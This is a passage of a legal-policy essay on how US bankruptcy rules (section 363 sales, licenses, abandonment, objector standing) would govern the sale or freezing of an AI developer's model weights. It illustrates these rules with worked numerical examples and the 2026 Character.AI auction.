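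A valid claim on the weights would give the lender a say in any freeze. If everything except the weights sold for $80 million, that would cover the $60 million the lender is owed, and the lender would have little reason to object. If the other property were worth only $50 million, deleting the weights would destroy collateral the lender needed to be repaid in full. The lender could then demand compensation or ask the judge to lift the automatic stay so that it could take the weights itself.

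### Models built with other people's models and data

Many AI companies do not train their own models from scratch. Chafetz and colleagues describe some that adapt a closed model under license and others that pay for access to a model on its developer's servers. A company that only buys access has no weights to sell or freeze, while one that adapts a licensed model may hold valuable weights that it cannot freely transfer.

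A company generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive copyright or patent license without the licensor's consent, because the license is personal to the company that receives it. Although bankruptcy overrides many contractual bans on transfer, section 365(c)(1) preserves this restriction. Federal courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a license. According to Feldsher and colleagues, courts in the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits do not let the company keep it if the law would bar a transfer to somebody else, even when the company does not plan one. Courts in the First and Fifth Circuits consider whether the company actually intends to transfer it. The Third Circuit includes Delaware, where Character.AI filed. A company that had built its product on a licensed model could lose the right to use the model by filing there, unless the licensor agreed to let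 it keep the license.

The original developer therefore has something close to a veto, which it could use for safety by refusing consent or by agreeing only if the buyer kept the model's safeguards. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Monetization of Intellectual Property in Bankruptcy and Restructuring* (2022) notes that licensors may ask for a fee or set conditions stricter than those the Code imposes. But a licensor might care only about the fee, and some licenses already allow a transfer if the whole business is sold. If the developer does refuse, the adapted weights stay where they are, and nobody is responsible for sealing them.

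Models that anyone can download also have licenses. Baker Donelson warns that some of these licenses restrict how people may use the model or how many users a product may have, and that a sale could end the license or force a renegotiation. These terms may lower the price of a company that depends on such a model, but they offer the public little protection because others can still download the original.

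Spencer Fane reports that many licenses for training data restrict transfers or let the licensor withdraw when the licensee files for bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code often, but not always, blocks terms that end a contract because of a bankruptcy. If a license ends, it is unclear whether anyone may keep using a model trained on that data. A court could treat the model's weights as an adaptation of the data or as something new, and Spencer Fane says no court has settled the question.

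The buyer of a model trained on data taken without permission risks being sued for using it. A section 363 sale can protect the buyer from claims over what Exemplar did, but not from claims over the buyer's own use of the model, so a careful buyer would bid less. A lower bid reduces what creditors would lose in a freeze, though a model's copyright problems have nothing to do with how dangerous it is.

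Baker Donelson, Spencer Fane, Chafetz and colleagues, and Feldsher and colleagues all treat limits on transfer as threats to value. None considers whether a company might keep a model off the market because of what it can do. Chafetz and colleagues also deliberately exclude companies that both develop and provide their own models, the companies most likely to own something worth freezing.

These lawyers had little case law to work from. The best-known AI bankruptcy they discuss, Builder.ai's June 2025 filing in Delaware, mainly concerned alleged fraud, including claims that human programmers did work the company credited to AI. Their silence about freezing a model is therefore weak evidence of what a judge would decide, but better evidence of the advice Exemplar's managers would get. Lawyers like these would advise the managers and the likely buyers.

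### Selling the same weights more than once

Exemplar can sell a copy of its weights and keep the original, which it could not do with a factory. It may raise the most money by selling several non-exclusive licenses, which let each holder use the model without stopping others from using it. Each additional license lowers the value of the others because the holders may compete. The invented prices below show how several licenses could still bring in more than a single exclusive sale.

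| Number of buyers | Price each would pay | Total for the estate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with exclusive rights | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $14 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $8 million | $32 million |

At these prices, the duty to maximize value favors selling copies to three buyers. A charity that wanted to buy the weights and delete them would have to offer $33 million to match them, even though no single buyer values the model at more than $20 million. Each of the three buyers would also have to protect its copy, and a leak from any of them could make the model available to everyone.

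In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said that it was seeking to "sell, license or dispose of" its assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one bidder won the AI models, Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual license to certain intellectual property, and Google had already obtained a non-exclusive license to the company's language-model technology in 2024.

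Licenses granted before the bankruptcy are hard to undo. If Exemplar rejects a license to its intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the licensee keep its rights as long as it keeps paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks a license to weights protected as trade secrets would probably qualify. The American Bankruptcy Institute adds that the company must hand over the "embodiment" of the property if the license provides for it. For an AI model, that could mean a copy of the weights, so Exemplar might have to deliver its model to a partner even if everyone else in the bankruptcy had agreed to seal it.

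Customers can also arrange to receive a copy if their supplier fails, through an escrow in which a third party holds the weights and releases them when a specified event occurs. Baker Donelson recommends escrow triggered by insolvency and says the practice is spreading. This is sensible protection for a business that depends on Exemplar's model, but it makes the model harder to freeze because the company's failure could itself give more people copies. A credible freeze would have to start with a list of everyone who has a copy or a right to one.

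### How quickly weights lose value

A model's price depends heavily on the alternatives buyers have, including free ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

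If those gaps persist, a free model could match the general ability of a leading closed model within three to seven months of its developer's filing. Most failing developers would have weaker models than that when they file. Suppose Exemplar's weights are worth $20 million at filing and lose value evenly to zero over six months. Each month of delay then costs creditors about $3.3 million. Character.AI filed on October 12 and scheduled its auction for December 1, 50 days later. On the same schedule, Exemplar's weights would lose about $5.5 million in value before the auction.

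Creditors would therefore resist a long investigation into whether the model was safe to sell. They could reasonably object that a three-month study would cost them about $10 million in this example, even if the model passed.

The loss of value also means that a freeze costs creditors less over time. After six months, Exemplar could delete its weights at almost no cost to them. But by then deletion would protect the public less, because anyone could download a model of similar general ability. The best chance of preventing harm usually comes early, when creditors have the most to lose.

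Some models would keep their value for longer. Benchmark gaps measure general abilities, and a model trained on rare biological data might still be the best at a dangerous task long after free models had overtaken it at everything else. An unreleased model could also start with a larger lead than the released models in these comparisons. A late freeze could still be worthwhile in such cases, but the weights would also still be worth selling.

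### What happens to weights that nobody wants

The second premise is false if nobody will buy the weights. The estate then usually abandons them under section 554, which covers property that is burdensome or nearly worthless. The trustee or another party in interest can ask for abandonment, and creditors have a chance to object. DailyDAC explains that the estate gives up both its rights and its obligations in the property. If the company listed the weights among its assets and the trustee has not dealt with them by the time the case closes, they normally go back to the company automatically.

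After a Chapter 7 case, the company may have no employees, money or office. Its former directors might have the legal power to decide what happens to the weights but no budget to protect them. A lender with a claim on the weights could try to take them. The cloud provider might erase its copy if nobody pays for storage, while an engineer might keep another on an old laptop. This is not a freeze, because nobody would have committed to sealing or deleting every copy.

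A trustee can be more likely to abandon a model because it is dangerous. A model that attracts lawsuits or is expensive to guard is burdensome to the estate, and a trustee who cannot find a buyer has a financial reason to abandon it. However, in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

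A trustee could ask the judge for permission to delete worthless weights instead of abandoning them. The duty to maximize value would not be much of an obstacle, because creditors would lose only the cost of the deletion. But finding and erasing every copy could take weeks of an engineer's time, while abandonment requires little more than a notice and perhaps a hearing, so somebody outside the estate might have to pay the difference.

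### How a frontier developer would differ from a small one

Exemplar is a fairly small company. If a frontier developer, one of the few that build the most capable models, went bankrupt, the likely buyers would be rival developers, large cloud companies and perhaps governments. They could afford to run the model at scale and train it further. Foreign buyers might face export controls. A rival might also buy the weights mainly to keep them from other rivals, then leave them unused. This would be something like a freeze, but the buyer could end it at any time.

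A small bankrupt developer would attract bids from competitors, customers who depended on its product, and funds that specialize in failed companies' assets. Its weights might not be what bidders want most. Spencer Fane argues that an AI company's most valuable property may be its internal messages, engineering records and customer service logs, which other developers can use as training data. If bidders mostly wanted data, the company could leave the weights out of the sale without losing much money. If they wanted a working product, they might withdraw if the model were excluded.

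Either company could store a copy of its weights cheaply, but a frontier developer would need more security. A small developer with an unremarkable model might need only an encrypted drive, a locked safe and somebody responsible for both. A frontier developer's weights would attract the most capable thieves, including foreign intelligence services. Its estate would need to keep its security specialists while many of them were looking for other jobs, and to limit what each bidder could see or copy when examining the model.

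The estate would pay to protect the model weights from theft as a cost of the bankruptcy, before unsecured creditors received anything. Creditors of a frontier developer would probably accept even a large bill while they waited for a sale, because a theft could destroy much of what they hoped to recover. If the weights were never going to be sold, creditors would have no financial reason to keep paying for security.

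## How a buyer is chosen in a section 363 sale

The argument's third premise is that courts approve the most valuable bid, though no provision of the Bankruptcy Code requires them to. Section 363(b), reprinted in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363*, allows a trustee to sell property outside the ordinary course of business "after notice and a hearing" but gives no test for choosing among buyers. Judges ask sellers for a business reason and then mostly trust their choice. The highest cash offer usually wins, but a lower one can win if it leaves creditors better off.

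### From the first motion to closing

The search for a buyer often starts before the company files for bankruptcy. An investment banker contacts possible buyers, has them sign confidentiality agreements and gives them access to a data room, an online collection of documents about the company. *Auction Theory* (Peterman, Carey et al., 2025) explains that a proper search may involve hundreds of possible buyers, a selected few or only the one logical buyer. The company tries to sign a stalking horse before filing so that it enters bankruptcy with a minimum price already set.

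Next, the company asks the judge to approve bidding procedures, which set the deadlines and the requirements for a bid. According to Goodwin, the hearing on this request typically takes place at least 21 days after the company makes it. If somebody outbids the stalking horse, the procedures usually give it a break-up fee of 3 to 5 percent of its price, plus its expenses up to a limit. Many courts, including Delaware's, cap the fee at 3 percent. Some judges presume the fee is valid unless there is evidence of self-dealing, but the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges, allows it only if it is necessary to preserve the value of the estate.

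Suppose Exemplar's stalking horse offers $100 million, with a $3 million break-up fee, $1 million for expenses and a minimum increase of $1 million. The next bidder must then offer at least $105 million, of which $4 million would go to the stalking horse.

These procedures can exclude a buyer who wants to seal the weights. Bidders commonly have 30 to 60 days to examine the company. They must put down a deposit of 5 to 10 percent and prove they have the money, and they cannot make the offer depend on raising it later. A charity would have trouble collecting $100 million in that time. Competing bids must also have much the same terms as the stalking horse's, and Peterman and colleagues note that the procedures may bar bids for a different grouping of assets. If the stalking horse had offered to buy all of Exemplar, a group that wanted only the weights might not qualify. It would have to object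 at the first hearing or find a partner to buy the rest of the business. It could also try to become the stalking horse, and would then collect the break-up fee if it lost.

If nobody else qualifies, the company cancels the auction and the stalking horse wins. Otherwise the bidders raise their offers in turn, sometimes over several days, and the company picks a winner after consulting the creditors' committee and the secured lenders. At a second hearing, it presents evidence that the process was fair and that the winning bid was the highest or otherwise best. If the judge signs the sale order, the buyer pays and the company hands over the property, a step called closing. Many sales take place within 60 to 90 days of filing.

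### The business reason a judge must find

A section 363 sale can dispose of a company's main asset before creditors and shareholders have voted on a plan. The leading case on when judges should allow this involved Lionel, the toy train maker, which entered Chapter 11 in February 1982 after heavy losses in its toy stores. Its most valuable asset was an 82 percent stake in Dale Electronics, a profitable manufacturer of electronic components. In 1983 Lionel asked to sell the stake, and Peabody International won the bidding at $50 million, up from an opening offer of $43 million.

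Lionel's chief executive testified that the company would have preferred to keep the shares and was selling them only because the creditors' committee insisted. An investment banker thought the price was fair but knew of no reason buyers would be less interested in six months. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale anyway. The shareholders' committee appealed, with support from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

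The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Cardamone (1983) held in *Committee of Equity Security Holders v. Lionel Corporation* that a judge must find "a good business reason" for the sale in the evidence presented at the hearing, and that pleasing the major creditors was not such a reason.

This was a compromise between two older positions. For more than a century, courts had mostly reserved early sales for property that was perishable or losing value, such as handkerchiefs that would be hard to sell after Christmas. Congress left that limit out of the 1978 Code, so Cardamone did not require an emergency. But unlimited power to sell would have let companies avoid the disclosure and voting that protect creditors and shareholders when a company proposes a plan.

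Cardamone suggested several factors for judges to consider, including the asset's share of the estate, the time since filing, the prospects for a plan and how the price compares with appraisals. Perhaps the most important was whether the asset was gaining or losing value. Dale was doing well, so Lionel could wait to sell. Exemplar's weights lost about $3.3 million a month in the earlier example, which makes them more like the handkerchiefs. The decision is therefore little help to someone who wants to delay the sale of an AI model.

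The dissenting judge, Ralph Winter, thought the majority had given shareholders a veto that they would use to bargain for a larger payout. Every feasible plan for Lionel involved selling the Dale shares for cash, and few buyers would commit $50 million while they waited for a plan that might fail.

Judges now often approve early sales of whole companies. According to the law firm Venable (2002), a company has to show a sound business purpose, reasonable notice, a fair price and good faith. But the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York has cited Lionel for the rule that a company cannot routinely sell everything at the start of a Chapter 11 case over an objection.

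None of these tests mentions the public. Cardamone's list of factors was open-ended, but it was meant to serve the interests of the company, its creditors and its shareholders. The business-reason test could also work against a freeze. Section 363(b) covers the use of property as well as its sale, so deleting Exemplar's main asset would probably require the judge's approval and a business reason. Managers could satisfy the test if guarding the model cost more than anyone would pay for it, but they would find it much harder to present a danger to strangers as a business reason.

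### What makes a bid the best one

Once a company has a good reason to sell, judges usually defer to its choice of buyer. Goodwin notes that until the judge approves the sale, the company can typically change its mind about the winning bidder if its fiduciary duties require it.

The phrase "highest or otherwise best" allows the company to choose a lower bid. National Law Review's *The Practical Guide to a 363 Asset Sale* (2025) advises sellers to consider not only price but also how likely the sale is to close, how it will be financed and which liabilities the buyer will take on. Exemplar's creditors might do better with $95 million in cash this week than with $100 million that depends on a bank loan or a long antitrust review. In the 2015 bankruptcy of the retailer Family Christian, a bidder complained that the company had passed over its higher offer in favor of an insider's. According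 to Peterman and colleagues, the Michigan bankruptcy court wrote that a seller should weigh conditions, timing and other uncertainties.

All these considerations affect how much money creditors will receive and when. A promise to seal the weights matters under this standard only if it has a financial effect. It might have one, because a rival developer's bid could face a merger review that a charity's would not. The promise could also decide between two bids of nearly equal value. If Exemplar's managers had a reasonable financial case for either buyer, a judge would be reluctant to overrule their choice of the one that would keep the model sealed. It is unclear how large a price difference they could justify this way. A judge would defer to them less if the bid with that promise came from Exemplar's founders, because judges examine sales to insiders more closely.

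Judges sometimes turn down a higher offer. In 2023, Centre Lane won an auction for the assets of the kitchenware company Instant Brands with a bid of $122.6 million. The losing bidder offered $136 million the next day, and Instant Brands wanted to consider it. The Texas bankruptcy judge refused to reopen the auction unless the deal with Centre Lane fell through, saying that "a few more dollars is irrelevant" to protecting the integrity of the process.

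The late offer was about 11 percent higher, so premise 3 is not literally true. But the judge was protecting auctions, which raise money for creditors only if bidders believe the announced deadline will be enforced. This rule would protect a group that won Exemplar's weights in order to seal them if a rival later offered more. It would probably also defeat a group that took too long to raise its money.

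### Who may object to a sale

Parties in interest may object to a Chapter 11 sale under section 1109(b). The test from *Truck Insurance*, a 2024 decision in favor of an insurer, is whether someone is "sufficiently concerned with, or affected by, the proceedings" (quoted in Daniels, *Insurers Have Standing to Object to Chapter 11 Plans*). Those who qualify get a voice in the case but no vote or veto. Swanson notes in a commentary on the decision that the justices left open how to treat "truly peripheral parties".

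A member of the public worried about AI risk would probably be peripheral to a bankruptcy case. Georgia Bankruptcy Blog's *Do Activists Have Standing to Object to a Chapter 11 Plan* describes a close precedent from 2010. Longtime readers of Florida's *St. Augustine Record* objected to its owner's reorganization because they thought poor news coverage endangered democracy. The bankruptcy court called them strangers to the case because they had no money at stake and raised "public interest issues" unrelated to the company's financial recovery.

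The newspaper decision predates *Truck Insurance*, and a safety group could argue that a threat to people's lives affects them more directly than poor local news coverage does. But the readers had at least subscribed to the paper, while people who fear what a buyer might do with Exemplar's model may never have dealt with Exemplar.

In June 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware took a fairly generous approach to objectors in *In re AIO US, Inc*, a case involving talc claims and companies connected to the cosmetics brand Avon. The court wrote that judges should consider an objection on its merits if it is unclear whether the objector qualifies. They may disregard a true stranger who seems to be seeking a tactical advantage, but they must still decide whether the company's request is proper. They should consider any objection about the basic fairness of the process, no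 matter who raises it. A safety group might therefore get a hearing if it had evidence that Exemplar had rigged the auction, but evidence that the model was dangerous would not raise a question about the fairness of the process.

Outsiders can also ask to intervene. In *In Re Public Service Co. of New Hampshire*, Yacos (1988) described the rule at the time: a judge could admit "any interested entity" for cause, which usually meant an economic or similar interest. A state attorney general could also appear for consumers who were creditors. The bankrupt company part-owned the Seabrook nuclear plant, and those asking to be heard included citizens' groups that had taken part in the plant's licensing. The company replied that the public should take its concerns to regulators. That reply would be less convincing in Exemplar's case, because no federal agency licenses AI models the way one licenses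 nuclear plants. Yacos also warned that admitting too many participants could slow a reorganization.

The simplest way to be heard at a sale hearing is to be a creditor. A customer who had paid Exemplar $200 in advance could appear as one. But the Delaware court noted that objectors may generally assert only their own rights, so the customer might have to explain how the sale would harm a $200 claim.

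### Why a closed sale is hard to undo

Someone who objects to a sale and loses can appeal, but the sale may close first, and one lawyer quoted by the National Law Review calls a closed sale "almost impossible to unwind". Under section 363(m), a successful appeal does not affect a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith, even if the buyer knew about the appeal, unless a court had stayed (paused) the sale. The rule helps creditors because buyers would pay less for property they might have to give back.

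The Supreme Court slightly weakened this protection in 2023, in a case from the bankruptcy of the retailer Sears. As the Congressional Research Service's *Unanimous Supreme Court Rules Bankruptcy Sale Statute Is Not Jurisdictional* (2023) explains, Transform had bought most of Sears's assets and used its rights under the deal to take over a lease at the Mall of America. The landlord appealed. Transform told the court that it would not rely on section 363(m), then relied on it after losing. The justices held unanimously that the section does not remove an appeals court's power to hear a case. A buyer can therefore lose its protection by failing to raise it in time, though a well-advised buyer of Exemplar's weights would raise it.

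An objector needs a stay before the sale closes and has little time to get one. A sale order ordinarily takes effect after 14 days, but the judge can waive this waiting period. Objectors must normally first ask for a stay from the bankruptcy judge who has just approved the sale. The judge may require a bond to cover what a stay could cost creditors.

These rules matter more for weights than for most property. If a court cancels the sale of a factory because the buyer acted in bad faith, the company can get the factory back. But a buyer could copy Exemplar's weights within hours of closing, then train new versions or share them with partners. A court could order the buyer to return the model and delete every copy, but it would struggle to confirm that none remained. So even an objector who would win on appeal needs to stop the transfer before the buyer receives the weights.

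A judge could reduce the risk by ordering Exemplar to keep the weights until the deadline for appeals had passed. Creditors might resist, since the model would be older by then and the buyer would probably pay less for it. A rival bidder could also face this risk if a safety group bought the weights and deleted them immediately, because there would be nothing left to win on appeal.

### How someone could buy a freeze

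Suppose a developer much larger than Exemplar owes $400 million to a secured lender and $2 billion to unsecured creditors. A rival lab bids $900 million in cash for the whole company. Ignoring bankruptcy costs and priority claims, the lender receives $400 million, and the remaining $500 million gives the unsecured creditors 25 cents on the dollar.

A group that wants to seal the weights holds $1.2 billion of the unsecured claims. It bids $650 million in cash and agrees to take nothing on its claims if it wins. A 2024 bid for the media company Infowars relied on a similar arrangement. After the lender receives its $400 million, $250 million remains for the other unsecured creditors, whose claims total $800 million. They receive 31.25 cents on the dollar, more than they would get from the rival, although the group offers $250 million less in cash.

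| | Rival bids $900 million | Group bids $600 million | Group bids $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lender receives | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $500 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| Claims sharing that money | $2 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| Other creditors' recovery | 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| Group receives on its claims | $300 million | nothing | nothing |

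The group's break-even bid is $600 million, enough to repay the lender and match what the other creditors would get from the rival's offer. Those creditors hold 40 percent of the unsecured claims, so the rival's offer would give them 40 percent of $500 million, or $200 million.

The waiver costs the group the $300 million it would have received if the rival had won. Including its $650 million in cash, the group gives up $950 million to control the weights, $50 million more than the rival offered. The extra $50 million goes to the other creditors. In effect, the group is outbidding the rival and paying part of the price with its claims. It may recover some of the cost by selling the rest of the business.

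The rival could raise its offer, but each additional dollar would be shared among $2 billion of claims, while a dollar from the group is shared among only $800 million. The rival therefore has to add $2.50 to match each extra dollar from the group, and would need to bid $1.025 billion to give the other creditors 31.25 cents on the dollar.

A judge would have good reasons to approve the group's bid. The lender recovers everything, shareholders get nothing from either bid, and the other creditors gain. Because those creditors gain, the company can rebut the objection, based on Lionel, that it is merely pleasing its largest creditors. The rival lab would have trouble objecting, because courts generally do not let a losing bidder challenge a sale unless the bidder questions the fairness of the process.

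The bid would be weaker if some of the group's claims were doubtful. If only $800 million of them were valid, the rival's bid would also pay 31.25 cents, and the group's advantage would disappear. The company would need to examine those claims before choosing a winner. In Chapter 7, the trustee would have a personal reason to examine them closely, because $250 million less in cash would lower the ceiling on the trustee's fee by $7.5 million.

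The group would take a legal risk if it tried to save money by persuading the rival not to bid. Under section 363(n), if an agreement among potential bidders controlled the price, the trustee can cancel the sale or recover the shortfall from those who made the agreement. The court can add punitive damages if they deliberately broke the rule. AI companies that agreed not to bid for a dangerous model could face the same penalties, even if safety was their only motive.

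A charity with no claims would have to beat the rival's $900 million in cash. It could buy claims from other creditors first, but creditors who expected 25 cents on the dollar would want about $300 million for $1.2 billion of claims, so the total cost would be much the same. A secured lender that wanted to seal the model would need less cash, because section 363(k) normally lets it bid the debt it holds. The lender in this example could bid up to $400 million this way, though it would give up its repayment if it sealed the weights. To beat the rival, it would have to add more than $500 million in cash.

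If nobody bids to seal the weights, the managers could still propose to seal them and reject the rival's bid. If the company had nothing else worth selling, the lender would then lose $400 million and the unsecured creditors $500 million, without compensation. The judge could not call this proposal the "otherwise best" bid, because it would not be a bid. The section 363 rules therefore allow a freeze only if a buyer pays for it.

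## The Character.AI bankruptcy auction of 2026

In the fall of 2026, the chatbot developer Character.AI offered its model weights in a section 363 sale. A company owned by an investment fund won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million for the weights, the app, the brand and adult users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general had tried to stop or change the sale, mostly to protect users' conversations. As of early December, the judge had not yet approved the sale. Character.AI was a small developer without a frontier model, so its case is better evidence of how the sale process handles outside objections than of what a judge would do with a dangerous model.

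### Why the company needed a buyer

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users design characters with their own personalities and talk to them. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had raised about $150 million by mid-2024. Google paid $2.7 billion that year to license Character.AI's technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). Character.AI later switched to adapting open-weight models, which other developers release for anyone to download. The weights it put up for sale in 2026 were therefore partly other developers' work, and a rival could get the original models for free.

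The company also faced lawsuits over harm to children. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship. That case settled and, according to Jones, ended in October 2026. Kentucky's attorney general alleged that the company had used children's personal disclosures to improve its model. Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

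These disputes deterred buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, describes a court declaration by the company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer. According to the declaration, an earlier bank approached about 28 parties after August 2025, mostly potential buyers and investors. The product and its users impressed them, but they thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The bank obtained one proposal, which the company considered unworkable.

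Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026, as case 26-11603. It ran the sale itself as debtor in possession. According to AiSeek, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. The service had 12 million monthly users (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*), but the company was still spending more cash than it took in.

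Disney had already hired most of the staff. Rijo expected the app to close unless somebody presented a plan by mid-December to keep it running. Anyone who wanted the service shut down might have only needed to wait. But the weights would have stayed with a company that had few employees, and nobody would have had to seal or delete them.

### Disney's license and the bid for everything else

In September 2026, before the filing, the company was negotiating with two parties, and a committee of independent directors compared their proposals. The directors considered how likely each deal was to go through and, in Dunayer's words, "Character's ability to safely operate its platform after a transaction". Directors can evidently give safety some weight when choosing between deals, but these directors were considering how safely the service would run, not whether to shut the models down.

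Disney, one of the two parties, agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to certain intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims. It paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy. Disney did not want the app or users' chats, which left them for another buyer. If the license entitles Disney to copies of any models, a later freeze would need Disney's cooperation as well as the buyer's.

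A coalition of states objected to the bidding rules. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and the court entered the order on November 4, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. That was 23 days after the filing. Bids were due on November 24, so a charity that wanted to buy the models and seal them would have had 43 days from the filing to raise the money.

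The order also let the company name a second stalking horse for everything Disney had left out. On November 14 it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The opening price was $10 million in cash, and the buyer would also take on certain debts. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the schedule of assets included all AI models and weights, the website and apps, the brand, nine patents, users' account details and chats, and the accounts through which the company earned advertising money. The $10 million covered everything on the schedule, with no separate price for the weights.

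On November 19, Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the identity of the buyer's financial sponsor confidential. It argued that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge would approve the lead bidder only if the company named its backer. The company then identified the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, and the judge approved the lead bidder on November 24.

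The dispute over the backer would be more serious if the model were dangerous, because its safety would depend heavily on who owned it. Under the bidding rules, the choice of lead bidder would have taken effect without a hearing if nobody had objected by November 18. The judge has no reason to ask who the buyer is unless someone is watching the case.

### What the contract required of the buyer

On November 5, Character.AI filed a 48-page template contract for the sale of its remaining assets. In October, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo found none of them in the template. Under its terms, the buyer would take the property "as is", and investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem on the company's side.

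The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 dealt with users in more detail. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes new statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. In a sale contract, statements like these are promises to the buyer that certain facts are true. They expire when the sale closes, so the buyer would generally have no claim under them if it later discovered that users had never consented. Smirks and Pangs made no commitments of its own about privacy or safety after closing in the contract.

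The contract also requires the judge's sale order to let users' chats and account data move to the buyer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order must find that the buyer is not liable for users' interactions with Character.AI before closing, and must not impose duties the buyer has not accepted.

The buyer has in effect made its price conditional on taking on no new obligations. A private contract cannot stop a judge from adding duties to an order, but if Shannon adds one that the buyer rejects, the buyer could presumably refuse to close, and creditors might lose the buyer's payment.

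A judge who wanted Exemplar's buyer to keep a model's safeguards would face the same choice. One bidder might offer $100 million for the model with no restrictions and $70 million if it had to keep the safeguards. Creditors would regard the safeguards as a $30 million loss. The judge would be in a stronger position if another bidder was willing to keep the safeguards and pay close to $100 million.

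Laws that apply after closing do not depend on the buyer's consent in the same way. California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, one day after the company expects the sale to close. Thomas Jackson and Douglas Baird favored rules like these, which apply to every company that runs such a service, whether or not it bought the service out of bankruptcy. But these laws regulate how an operator treats its users, so an owner could comply with them and still run and train the models.

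### What the attorneys general wanted

On October 14, two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that their notice reserved the right to object later, and that the National Association of Attorneys General supplied bankruptcy lawyers. States also objected to Disney's license.

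The states made their main objection to the Smirks and Pangs deal on November 20. By then their bipartisan coalition consisted of 41 states and the District of Columbia. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) reported in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* that more than 21 million U.S. accounts were affected, including more than 2.1 million belonging to users registered as minors. The data included IP addresses and risk scores the company had given flagged users. In some chats, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or doctors.

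According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. The buyer could also give the data to an affiliate or a later owner, and would not have to notify the judge, the attorneys general or the people who wrote the chats. The states further complained that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court. They argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

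Both sides could cite the company's privacy policy. The states quoted Character.AI's statement to users that it did not sell personal information for money. But another clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lets the company disclose certain information in a sale of its assets. According to Smalley, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous".

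Kentucky and Pennsylvania, both members of the coalition, were listed among the company's 20 largest unsecured creditors. They stood to gain from a higher price, but as law enforcers they asked for terms that would probably lower it. Other creditors did not have to share their priorities.

### The result of the auction

Character.AI held the auction on December 1 and announced the results the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license at the original $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, owns all of Smirks and Pangs.

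The backup bidder is Immersive Holdings LLC, which may buy the platform if the first deal falls through. Character.AI did not give the amount of Immersive's bid in its announcement, so it is unclear how close the bidding was. A backup bidder gives the judge somewhat more freedom to add duties to the sale order, because creditors might still have a buyer if Smirks and Pangs withdrew. But Immersive might object to the same duties.

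The auction worked well for creditors, raising the cash offered for the platform to nearly two and a half times the opening bid. The two deals bring in $44.7 million in cash, including the $7.5 million that Disney had already paid. Even before the costs of the case, that is less than $50 million, the low end of the company's estimate of its liabilities. Some of the non-cash part of the winning bid may be debts that the buyer is taking on, which would narrow the gap. Even so, creditors probably cannot count on full payment, and any condition that reduced the price would cost them money.

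The company also changed what it was selling, writing in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. The table compares the states' main requests with the situation in early December.

| What the states asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | The judge approved it after the company named its backer |
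| Leave out children's chats | The company says it will exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 |
| Leave out other sensitive data | Adults' accounts and chats still go to the buyer |
| Leave out models trained on sensitive data | The winning bid still includes the AI models |
| Add conditions that protect users | The judge has yet to decide on the sale order |

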